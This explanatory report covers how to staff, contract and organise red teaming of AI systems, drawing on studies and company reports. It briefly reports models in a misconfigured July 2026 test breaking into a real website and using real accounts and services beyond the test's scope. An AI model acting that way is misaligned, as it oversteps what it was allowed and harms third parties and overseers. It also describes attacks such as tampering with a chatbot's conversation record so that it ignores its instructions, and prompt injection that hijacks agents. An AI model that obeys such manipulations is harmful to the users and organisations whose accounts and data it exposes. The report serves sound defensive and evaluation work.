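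Members said the model had definitely or probably broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders, a statistically significant difference. For discriminatory stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the two rules combined, members flagged 45% of cases. The paper's text gives the combined rate for outsiders as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which fits the separate results much better. The 15-point gap in the text therefore probably exaggerates the effect.

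The two groups of raters also read mostly different conversations. Members alone rated 59% of them, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both groups rated 17%. Some of the nine-point gap on hate speech could come from differences between the conversations, so a comparison limited to the 17% that both groups rated would be more convincing.

The written explanations suggest that members more often objected when the model alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype, while outsiders more often objected when a user said something offensive and the model did not challenge it. Outsiders also seemed more willing to excuse a reply that carried a disclaimer. A red team made up only of outsiders might therefore approve a reply because it ends with a polite warning, even though many of the people it describes would find it insulting.

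Members flagged more hate speech, but this doesn't prove that they were more accurate, because there is no answer key for hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets know more about it and have a stronger claim to decide whether it offends. This is partly a moral argument, and a company could reasonably accept it for hate speech without believing that members are always right. A question about a drug dose usually does have a right answer, but although the researchers had medical professionals and fact-checkers rate conversations in their own fields, they report no comparison with lay raters there.

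In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe how a rater's lack of knowledge can affect a rating. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 model responses and found that even a written rule for judging them was not always enough. A rater who can program can tell whether code would work, but may not recognise misinformation about the history of an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. This is one person's observation, and Wan and colleagues did not measure how often it happens. But it suggests that adding more raters won't help if they all lack the same knowledge.

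### When raters disagree

Red teams often treat disagreement between raters as noise and settle it by majority vote. This is reasonable if the raters are equally well informed and one of them misread the transcript, but it fails when a minority of raters know something the others don't.

If a team draws panels of three raters at random from a pool in which one person in eight is Hispanic, about the same share as in the STAR study, only about 4% of panels will have two or more Hispanic members. On almost every panel, the other raters could outvote the people best placed to recognise an insult to Hispanic people. If they did, the result would be recorded as "no failure", with no sign that anyone had objected.

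Weidinger and colleagues replaced the vote with arbitration. Two raters each gave a score and a written reason. If their scores were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then added their own score and reason. The researchers kept all three judgements. In most cases the arbitrators weighed the arguments and agreed partly with each side.

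Overall agreement among the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous rules. For example, raters differed over whether a story that contains a stereotype also promotes it, and over whether the model is to blame when a user has tricked it. The policy staff who wrote the rules would have to decide what they mean, since adding more raters would not have resolved these disputes.

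If raters write down their reasons, the team can tell why they disagree. If one rater has misread the transcript, the team can correct the score. If the rule is ambiguous, the team should send it back to whoever wrote it. If a pharmacist objects to a dose that two engineers accepted, the team should normally follow the pharmacist or ask a second one.

Disputed outputs may also include many of the failures. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on 1,040 responses that they had labelled by hand. The evaluators all agreed on 928 responses and split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the human rater counted as successful attacks. A team that discarded disputed cases would have missed those 39. The proportion may be quite different for a panel of people, since the evaluators were software and the human labels came from one person. Even so, a red team short of expert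 time could sensibly have its experts read the disputed outputs first.

Raters can also disagree because one is judging whether the model did what the attacker wanted, while another is judging whether the output could hurt anyone. An absurd fake news story would count as a failure of the model only for the first rater. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. If two teams with different members report different failure rates, the reason may simply be that they used different definitions.

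### The case for instructions, time and access

Some of the apparent effect of who the testers are may come from the organisers' instructions. The topics in the STAR exercise closely followed its instructions, which assigned testers a rule to break, a level of aggression, a kind of use and sometimes a group to target. A quarter of the sampled conversations concerned gender and race bias because the researchers had asked for that topic.

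Weidinger and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of women of colour. They found no significant difference when they looked at race or gender alone. They could see the pattern only because the instructions had spread the attacks across the combinations.

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions more directly. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and had an AI model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An AI agent used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five models. After they dropped runs that failed for technical reasons, 20,812 results remained.

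The attack success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that a short instruction leaves the attacker free and a long one gives it plenty to work with, while a medium one restricts it without helping much.

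More specific instructions raised the success rate for some harms and lowered it for others. For psychological harm, the rate rose from 20.7% with the most general instructions to 22.7% with the most specific, but for harm to people's autonomy it fell from 19.2% to 15.3%. A manager therefore can't assume that naming the exact harm will produce more findings.

Feffer and colleagues also compared how the kind of harm named in the instructions and the choice of model affected the odds of success. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied those odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. This suggests that the kind of harm a red team looks for affects its success rate nearly as much as the model it tests.

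These results don't show that instructions matter more than people. Feffer and colleagues used AI agents as the testers and held expertise fixed, so they had no people to compare. Language models are known to be sensitive to wording, whereas a penetration tester with 20 years' experience may skim the instructions and work much the same way regardless. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the number of attacks suggests, because it comes from comparing only five original sets of instructions, which differed in other ways too. The general pattern did hold when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model.

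The time a tester spends on a conversation could matter as much as the wording of the prompts. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* cites research from 2025 in which models were about 71% more vulnerable after five turns of an English conversation than after one. When the testers combined several turns with a language other than English, vulnerability rose by up to 195%. Most conversations in Anthropic's exercise lasted between one and four turns, so a patient amateur might have found failures that a specialist in a hurry would miss.

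Organisations tend to give different kinds of testers different amounts of time and access. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises a review of six industry exercises. The review was done by the group of Hoda Heidari, who later co-wrote the framing study. The teams ranged from subject experts to samples of community members, and their time, access to the model and computing power varied with the type of team. If a company gives its experts two weeks with the unfiltered model and the public half an hour with the finished product, the experts will probably find more, but nobody could say how much of the difference came from their expertise.

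The choice of targets can also make a system look safer than it is. Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming AI* warns that a system may appear not to discriminate simply because nobody asked the testers to look for discrimination. It adds that very narrow targets discourage testers from looking beyond the risks already anticipated. Carnegie Mellon's review notes, however, that vague targets can lead testers to explore whatever is easiest. A team can reduce both risks by assigning specific targets for most of the exercise and leaving some time for testers to follow their own ideas.

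Good instructions often depend on expertise. If a nurse writes the instruction to look for missing swallowing problems, an engineer can carry it out hundreds of times. But having an expert follow someone else's detailed instructions may waste the expert's knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues say that specialists may find it harder to use what they know under a rigid template, and suggest offering them the template as a starting point.

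### How to compare testers fairly

The STAR study comes closest to varying only who the testers are. But it used one model, in English, with testers who all lived in the United States, and it examined race and gender rather than professional expertise. The model dates from January 2024, and those in Anthropic's exercise are older. Current models refuse many of the simple requests that once worked, so these studies can't show whether expertise matters more or less now. It could matter more because attacks require more skill, or less if the attacks that still work depend mainly on persistence.

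An organisation can get better evidence about its own system at modest cost. The hospital could ask ten nurses and ten engineers to make 20 attempts each, with the same instructions, time and access. It would need several people from each profession because 200 attempts by one nurse would mostly reveal that nurse's habits. The nurses and engineers would then rate all 400 transcripts without knowing who produced them.

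Suppose nurses and engineers rate the same transcripts. The nurses count 60 failures in the nurses' attempts and 58 in the engineers', while the engineers count 40 and 38. The two professions would be about equally good at causing failures, but the nurses would recognise about 20 more in each batch. The hospital should also sort the failures by type. If only the nurses' attempts showed the system missing swallowing problems, the hospital would have a reason to involve nurses in planning even though the totals are almost the same.

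With 200 attempts from each profession, the hospital could easily miss a small difference in attacking skill. It would be more likely to detect a difference in judgement, because both professions rate the same transcripts. If it can do only one part of the comparison, it should therefore have a few nurses re-read transcripts that the engineers have already passed.

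## Which work should employees do, and which should outsiders do?

A hospital can ask its own nurses about its AI assistant, but the company that built the assistant may not employ any, and it is even less likely to employ a virologist or a native speaker of Yoruba. The company can hire a specialist firm, invite individual experts, organise a public exercise, or run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the failures they report. It also has to decide what its own staff should keep doing, because outsiders usually see less of the system and leave when the exercise ends.

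### What employees do best

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Employees know the system and how the company built it, while outsiders bring independence, specialist knowledge and a fresh view. The forum's members have an interest in controlling their own testing, but they are right that employees' knowledge is useful. An employee of the bank can attack a new filter the day after an engineer writes it, without a contract or a briefing.

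Employees are also better placed to repeat old tests and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which a contractor who comes in twice a year could not do. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI checked that its defences still covered the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a rapid-response programme that works on new jailbreaks around the clock.

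*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests using internal teams where trade secrets or legal problems make outside testing impractical. It also suggests that employees examine a new model first, so that the company can tell outsiders where to concentrate.

### What a specialist firm can add

Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, tested a bank's chatbot before launch. Daniels and Muneer (2026) report in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* that the testers quickly found an exposed connection through which they could take control of the database server. The testers also found that the chatbot accepted whatever record of the conversation the customer's browser sent back. By altering that record, they got the model to ignore its instructions and made unauthorised changes to accounts.

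The model was only part of the problem, and an experienced penetration tester would have recognised the rest from ordinary web applications. A bank whose AI engineers had spent months improving the chatbot's refusals could easily have missed the problem. Daniels and Muneer work for Mandiant, which sells this kind of test, and they don't say what the bank's own staff had already tried. Still, the case is a good argument for hiring conventional security testers if a company has none.

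A specialist firm can also reuse an expensive set of tests on many systems, while few companies could justify building one to test a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from two such firms. Gray Swan ran 1,810 prompt-injection attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a cybersecurity specialist, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, while the earlier model solved 34.

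### How OpenAI engages outside experts

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe the company's procedure as of November 2024.

OpenAI's staff choose the risk areas first, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is likely to do better than the last. For each area, they try to identify who might be harmed, by whom and how. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL·E 3, they were more concerned about misleading and biased images. Outside experts can narrow or widen the list of areas.

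Next, the staff select people, considering their profession, education, age, gender, location and languages. They may approach individuals, university groups or specialist firms. Researchers could also apply through OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, an open invitation issued in December 2024 to try the company's next models. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers may gain an unfair advantage in their research or business. A virologist with a start-up, for example, could learn what a model can do months before any competitor. The company should therefore ask about such interests before it grants access.

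The third decision is which version the experts will test:

- A version without safeguards can reveal early signs of what the model is capable of, but it is harder to use, and many of its failures may be gone before release.
- A version with some safeguards lets experts test the model's refusals, though it won't be as safe as the finished product.
- A nearly finished version may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that will operate after launch.
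- The released product has all its protections, but by then customers are using it too.

A company can give testers more than one version of a system. OpenAI gave the testers of its o1 models several versions between early August and mid-September 2024. It also gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, so that the center's experts could learn how the system worked before they attacked the released product.

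The staff then write instructions that describe the model, its known limits and its safeguards, and explain which risks matter most and how to record results. Experts looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those testing a known risk may get a fixed list of topics and attackers to imitate. Testers can use the ordinary product to see what customers see, but they need a direct connection to the model to send thousands of prompts.

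The experts return their prompts and the model's replies, with a category, a severity rating and their reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then decide whether each reply broke an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they may have to write one. When outsiders tested GPT-4o's speech, for example, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its answers, which was unintended. OpenAI used the results to build defences against this and automatic tests for it.

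OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that the amount never depends on the results. Some organisations decline payment, and OpenAI doesn't publish its rates. Keeping payment independent of results removes the most obvious incentive to report good news, but an assessor who hopes for another invitation may still hesitate to embarrass the company. Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish.

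### How OpenAI's practice has changed

By November 2025, OpenAI was using outsiders for more than red teaming, which it defines as stress-testing particular safeguards. Outsiders also ran independent evaluations and reviewed OpenAI's methods, and, less formally, experts tried a model on tasks from their profession.

Outside reviews are useful when outsiders can't realistically run the test themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, its staff retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This took computing power and skills that few outside organisations have, so the company asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. A smaller company could similarly have employees run an expensive test and pay an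 outsider to spend a few days looking for mistakes in it.

For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited experts in biology to work with a version that would answer any request. They made up their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice, compared with an expert like themselves. In 2026 the company also held a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped define the threats from future models and choose evaluations to monitor them. The workshop thus involved experts before testing began, the same stage at which the hospital needed its nurse.

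Outsiders also need enough time and computing power. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the Institute allowed models to process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) rather than 10 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. An outside tester with a small budget may therefore give a company false reassurance. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the budget, the version and tools they used, the claim they were testing, and how they checked that the result was valid. A company hiring a much smaller firm could reasonably ask for the same four things.

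### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026. The company says that finding many of the most serious failures requires deep knowledge of a field, language or region that its own team may not have, and it calls outside expertise "essential" in many cases.

The first part of the alliance consists of gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some study how people could attack or misuse AI, and others how AI could help defenders, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* also reports. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft does not tell the researchers what to study or expect them to deliver anything for a product.

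According to Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, one laboratory at the University of Washington received $25,000. If all 18 received the same amount, the total would be $450,000, which is less than Microsoft would pay two senior security researchers for a year at the top of its advertised range. Emily Tseng, who runs the laboratory, had recently been a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research and had worked on the company's AI safety efforts there. A company's outside experts can therefore have existing ties to it, though this doesn't make Tseng's research less trustworthy.

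An unconditional gift protects the researchers' independence, but Microsoft can't rely on it to get a particular product tested in Telugu by October. The second part of the alliance, a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts that Microsoft is building, is meant to do that kind of work. Its members will join the red team's exercises when the team lacks a language, technical skill or cultural knowledge. The announcement does not give the number of specialists, their pay or which versions of Microsoft's systems they will see, so it is too early to judge how much the network will add.

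### Inviting the public

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) argues for involving people with no relevant expertise. The study, a collaboration between the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, included 26 interviews and observations of three public exercises.

Singh and colleagues' argument is partly about who decides what counts as a failure. They want evaluation to be based on people's everyday experience of harm and to start early enough for developers to act on it. For instance, a bank's customers might tell it that the chatbot's cheerful tone is unbearable when they are calling about a dead parent's account.

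Public exercises seldom give people that much influence. Singh and colleagues found that participants could evaluate only systems that companies had already built, and had no direct say in those still under development. They describe this as an imbalance of power. By the time the bank's customers complain about the chatbot's tone, the bank may have trained its staff and printed the leaflets. If it wants the public to influence the design, it should invite some customers before it builds the chatbot.

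The exercises also teach people how to use AI and where it fails, which is valuable but isn't evidence about the system. A library could run an excellent afternoon for 60 people and learn very little that the developer didn't already know. Singh and colleagues relied on interviews and observation, so they cannot say how many failures the public finds for a given amount of money.

They also object to most red teaming, whether by experts or the public, because testers usually just send prompts to a model, whereas military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system. A member of the public can show that the bank's chatbot gives bad advice about debt, but only someone with access to the bank can discover that nobody there reads the complaints.

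### Paying for individual findings

A bug bounty attracts people the company would never have thought to invite, and it pays only for results. OpenAI opened one for security flaws in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that within about a day outsiders had identified 14 flaws and the average payment was $1,287.50. Most payments were between $200 and $300, but one was $6,500. By March 2026 OpenAI had rewarded 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

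If the early average had held, 409 rewards would have cost about $527,000 over three years, roughly what one senior employee would earn. This suggests that rewards are not expensive for a large developer, although a single day's average is a weak guide and the company also has to pay staff to read the reports, including incorrect ones.

Bounties work less well for failures that occur only intermittently. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate bounty for safety and abuse (OpenAI, 2026). It rewards a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule spares the company's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks, which a patient attacker can repeat until they succeed. A company with such a rule needs its own staff or contractors to look for these rarer failures.

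The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks too, but OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which took applications from April to June 2026, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get the model to answer all of the program's five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial successes. Only people OpenAI had vetted could take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they found.

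A company that runs a bounty also doesn't learn what people tried without success. If nobody reports a failure in the Portuguese version of its product, that version may be safe, or nobody may have tested it.

### The five sources compared

| | System access | Speed | Published cost | Confidentiality | Independence | Failures it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Potentially everything, including unreleased versions | Can start the same day | $142,800 to $274,800 base salary for one senior post at Microsoft | Strongest | Weakest | Failures in early versions, and old failures that return |
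| Contracted specialists | Whatever the contract allows | Usually weeks, plus time to agree terms | Usually private | Depends on the contract | Moderate, since the client pays and sets the scope | Security failures and tests that need special equipment |
| Invited domain experts | From an early version to the finished product | About six weeks for OpenAI's o1 | OpenAI gives no rates | Usually a non-disclosure agreement | Moderate, and higher if they decline payment | Errors that only a professional would recognise |
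| Public exercises | Usually a finished system | Slow to organise, quick to run | No standard figure | Weak | High, although the organiser chooses the tasks | Everyday problems and harms that insiders overlook |
| Bug bounties | Usually the public product | Continuous but unpredictable | From about $200 to $25,000 in OpenAI's cases | Weak if public, stronger if private | High, although the company decides what earns a reward | Failures that one person can reproduce and prove |

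The entries are inferences from how each arrangement works, except for the figures and OpenAI's and Microsoft's practices. An embedded assessor, who has access similar to an employee's, falls between the first two rows.

Judging by the table, most companies should use employees for continuous testing and outsiders to fill particular gaps. The bank's staff should test each new version of the chatbot. The bank should also hire penetration testers before launch and ask a debt counsellor to help plan the tests and read some of the replies. A public bounty makes sense later, once the bank has fixed the easy problems and won't be paying outsiders to find them.

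### What to put in the contract

A company that hires testers is asking strangers to break into its system and keep notes. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises it to choose a reliable third party and agree the following terms:

- **Confidentiality.** The contract should say how the testers will handle confidential information. OpenAI's published contract excerpts go further than many testers might expect, and treat even the terms of the agreement as confidential. In one excerpt the duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets.
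- **Security measures.** The testers will hold a list of ways to attack the bank, so the bank should specify how they store it. The Institute notes that suitable measures may differ between countries.
- **No subcontracting.** If the bank vets one firm and that firm passes the work to freelancers, the vetting was pointless.
- **Audits.** The bank needs the right to check, where necessary, that the testers are keeping their promises.
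- **Liability.** The parties should agree in advance who pays if a test goes wrong, for example by shutting down the payments system for an afternoon. The Institute suggests an indemnity or a disclaimer of liability.

Two accidents in July 2026 suggest adding some terms for tests of agents. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular meant to test OpenAI's models in a simulated network with no internet connection, but set up the network incorrectly. An imaginary target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the website. In the other accident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access without telling them explicitly what they could do with it. Models from OpenAI and another developer then used real accounts and services that were not part of the test.

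The Institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI says it learned of the problem on 3 August. A contract can set a deadline for reporting such problems. It should also specify which systems are off limits, who checks that the test network is isolated, and when testers must stop. OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees these points with outside testers, and says it will recommend security controls to them for the riskier tests.

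### How to judge a vendor

Many firms now sell AI red teaming, and some sell little more than a list of well-known jailbreaks. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is a guide to judging the quality of these services, and covers both consultancies and automated tools.

According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP tells buyers to look for vendors who hold long conversations with a system, design tests for the particular product and can reproduce what they find. A person should verify every serious finding, and the report should explain how it would affect the business. Bad signs include promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and scores that the vendor can't explain. If the product is an agent, the vendor should check its actions, not just its replies.

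OWASP also suggests that buyers ask how long the vendor keeps prompts and replies, who can see them, and whether the vendor passes them to another company's model. The last question is especially important for a hospital, because a vendor that uses an outside model as a judge may be sending it patient records.

The German security firm usd, which sells such tests, finds the guide useful but too general. In *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria …"* (2026), the firm objects to dividing systems into "simple" and "advanced", because even a simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real transactions. Mandiant's bank example supports this objection. The firm also thinks that OWASP gives too much prominence to automated tools and too little attention to the websites, apps and databases around the model. A buyer can address all three complaints by giving each vendor a diagram of the whole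 system and asking what it would attack first, and why. A good answer will mention customer records or payments before rude replies from the model.

### Testing without a permanent team

Ahmad and colleagues admit that their kind of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may be unable to do it on any scale. A small company can still divide the work using the three strategies in OWASP's *AI security testing*: conventional security testing, checking that the model performs its intended job, and testing whether it withstands attacks specific to AI. The company may already pay somebody for the first, and its employees can do much of the second. It may need to hire a specialist only for the third.

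Suppose a company with 40 employees sells an assistant that books appointments at clinics. It could put one employee from outside the product team in charge of testing, for perhaps a day a week. Its usual penetration testers would check the logins and the database. A nurse and a receptionist from a client's clinic could spend a day each writing difficult requests, such as one from a parent trying to book for a child with a different surname. The company would then hire an AI specialist for two weeks before launch.

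The contract should require the specialist to hand over every prompt, reply and log. The company's engineers can then turn the successful attacks into automatic tests and run them after each change, so the two weeks of expensive work stay useful for longer. The company should also ask its model's supplier for any red-teaming results. These won't reveal faults in the booking system, but they may save the specialist from repeating the supplier's work.

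The Japan AI Safety Institute says that after launch a company can test one part of the system at a time or concentrate on one threat. The booking company might test the patient database in spring and the assistant's conversations in autumn. The company should not offer a bounty until someone has time to answer the reports.

If even this is too expensive, the company can build a product that needs less testing. An assistant that only suggests appointments, and leaves a receptionist to book them, can do much less damage than one that can open and change patients' records.

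## Where should the team sit, and what weakens it?

The employee who runs testing at the 40-person booking company works outside the product team but still reports to a manager. If that manager is the head of sales, who has promised the assistant to clinics by March, the employee may find it hard to report a serious failure in February. A larger company can put its red team in the security department, in a responsible-AI group (the staff who set and apply the company's rules on harm from AI), or in a separate unit that serves both. The choice affects what the team tests and who listens to it.

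### Three places for the team

| | Within security | Within a responsible-AI group | Separate unit serving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The head of security | The staff who write the rules on harm | The unit's leader, with advice from both groups |
| Who pays | The security budget | The responsible-AI budget | A central budget, or the product teams that ask for tests |
| Who can delay a release | The head of security, if releases need security approval | The head of responsible AI, if releases need that group's approval | Whoever runs the company's release review |
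| What the team may neglect | Bias, bad advice and distressed users | Logins, databases and access rights | Products it has no time to test |

These are typical arrangements, inferred from what each department does, and individual companies will differ.

A security department usually has penetration testers already, and people take it seriously when it asks for a delay. It can also give testers a short reporting line to senior leadership. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft's red teams answer directly to its security chief, Tsyganskiy, though these may not include the AI Red Team. The main risk is a narrow scope. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. Two who worked for outsourcing firms saw the job mainly as imitating hackers, while staff at technology companies talked more about how the system and its users respond.

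In a responsible-AI group, the testers would sit beside people who can say whether a reply to a grieving user breaks a rule. At Microsoft, for example, the Office of Responsible AI decides which uses of AI the company restricts. Product teams must notify it of sensitive uses, such as those that affect people's safety or rights, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). But the testers would have to tell their own colleagues about gaps in the rules.

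Such a group's influence depends on who backs it. Microsoft says its management of responsible AI starts with the chief executive and extends down through senior leaders. Ren and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which companies treated AI ethics as a low-status chore and staff raised concerns at their own risk. A red team in a group with so little standing could find many failures without being able to delay a release.

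Microsoft's AI Red Team is the best-documented example of a separate unit. Siva Kumar told Ray that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin", and that one team should look at all of a system's risks before the system reaches customers. The team is independent of the product teams but, as Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, it works with the Office of Responsible AI to define the categories of harmful content.

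Microsoft's AI Red Team can't test everything, so it takes the systems that the company classes as high-risk. Developers generally red team the rest themselves, with a review before launch. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and the AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. The two periods only partly overlap, and one operation can cover several products, but most products probably still reach customers without the specialists having attacked them. Any independent check on those products has to come from the reviewer.

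The security department is probably the best place for the bank's team, as long as someone outside the department can add targets such as bad advice about debt. The choice of department may matter less than whether the person who sets the testers' pay also has to meet a launch date.

### Independent of the manager, but working together

The Japan AI Safety Institute requires the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the system, but wants that manager involved throughout. A planner who reported to the manager would have a motive to test the system less rigorously. The planner still needs to work with the manager to get the system diagrams, access rights and logs that a thorough test requires.

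The Institute's procedure for choosing risks gives the planner some protection. The planner speaks first and lists what an attacker might do. Data scientists and IT or security staff then judge whether each attack would work and how far the damage would spread. The manager, the domain experts and the risk department estimate the cost to the business last. At the bank, the planner would raise the risk that a customer might see a stranger's balance before the manager could call it unlikely. The manager could still argue about the cost, but would find it harder to keep the risk off the list.

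The manager's control of the budget is harder to guard against. The Institute tells the team to consider the budget and the release schedule when it sets the scope and length of the tests. It also advises leaving enough time for repairs, but a manager in a hurry could allow three days of testing and still claim to have followed the guide.

The bank could prevent this by having its head of risk approve the scope and length of the exercise before testing starts. To cut it short later, the manager would have to ask the head of risk and give a written reason.

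### Who fixes the problem, and who can stop the release?

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that Microsoft's AI Red Team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to develop remedies. The engineers who built a product know best what a change might break. Testers who had to fix everything they found would have less time for testing and perhaps less enthusiasm for finding difficult problems.

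However, a product team can put off an awkward fix until after the launch, so somebody else has to check. Microsoft has a central process to verify before release that teams have addressed the risks.

Small organisations often can't afford separate staff for testing and repair. Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed attacked systems and also worked out what to change. It's fine for a tester to suggest a repair, and it may save the engineers a day. But the tester who designed a repair shouldn't be the only person who decides whether it worked.

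Few red teams will have the power to stop a release. In its 2025 report, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. The promise is part of its framework for highly capable models, which at the time covered three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with serious cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy. Microsoft has since added loss of control. The company itself decides what counts as sufficient, and the framework isn't designed for problems such as a chatbot upsetting grieving customers.

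A red team doesn't necessarily need a veto over launches. If it had one, every argument about how serious a failure is would also be an argument about the launch date, and the testers would have to weigh commercial questions they know little about. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) accepts that an organisation need not address every risk its testers identify, but says it should know about those risks before deployment.

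A better arrangement gives the power to delay a launch to a senior person who has no stake in the date and whom the red team can reach directly. Anyone who wants to release a product despite a serious finding should have to sign for the decision, because managers tend to read a report more carefully when they will be held responsible for the result.

### How 17 people in China described the work

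The study by Ren and colleagues describes in unusual detail what happens to red teams inside organisations. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. The participants included testers inside companies, engineers who also did red teaming, two outsourced testers, a product manager and five university researchers.

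The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Only two were women. People who recruit their acquaintances may bring in others with the same complaints, and the study mostly gives the testers' side of disputes that blue-team engineers might remember differently. The interviews are good evidence of how pressure on a red team can work, but we can't tell from them how common it is, in China or anywhere else.

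Ren and colleagues group the problems into three types. "Resistance" is an organisation's refusal to make the changes a finding calls for, "mediocracy" is its habit of fixing only the worst harms, and "inertia" is the set of working habits that stop the team from finding much.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

Resistance often starts with bad timing. Of the 15 people in the main round of interviews, 11 said red teaming began after developers had built the software and four said it began just before release, though these groups may overlap. By then the company has spent most of the money, so a finding about the basic design could mean months of extra work.

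One outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that his team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester worked on AI weather-prediction software, where his team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied the system. The team also generated fake news of weather disasters, which managers at first thought they could use to promote the product on social media. When they understood what the attacks meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it.

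Both testers worked for outside firms, whose bosses may have been thinking about the next contract. A company that hires outside testers should therefore let them report to someone other than the manager whose product they are attacking.

Some conflict is normal. One tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Such disagreement can be healthy if the red team sometimes wins. An order to stop testing is different because it leaves flaws in place and prevents anyone from learning how bad they are.

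### Testing from a list of keywords

Several participants spent their time checking for harms that somebody else had already listed. One worked on a social media platform where an AI system wrote comments under users' posts. His team of four split a list of keywords among themselves, and their discussions never went beyond it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms that government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion had compiled. The expert wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

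A list of forbidden words makes testing quick and the result easy to report, but a chatbot can do a lot of harm without using any of them. For example, the bank's chatbot could advise a customer to take out a second loan to pay off a gambling debt.

Keyword lists reflect how China regulates online content, but a different kind of list could cause the same problem elsewhere. A European developer that tested its model only for the four risks named in the EU code would also miss bad advice about debt.

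Sometimes the low standard is deliberate. A tester at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her company didn't want to be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She explained that regulators were unlikely to single it out, and that the safest company would sacrifice its customers' experience.

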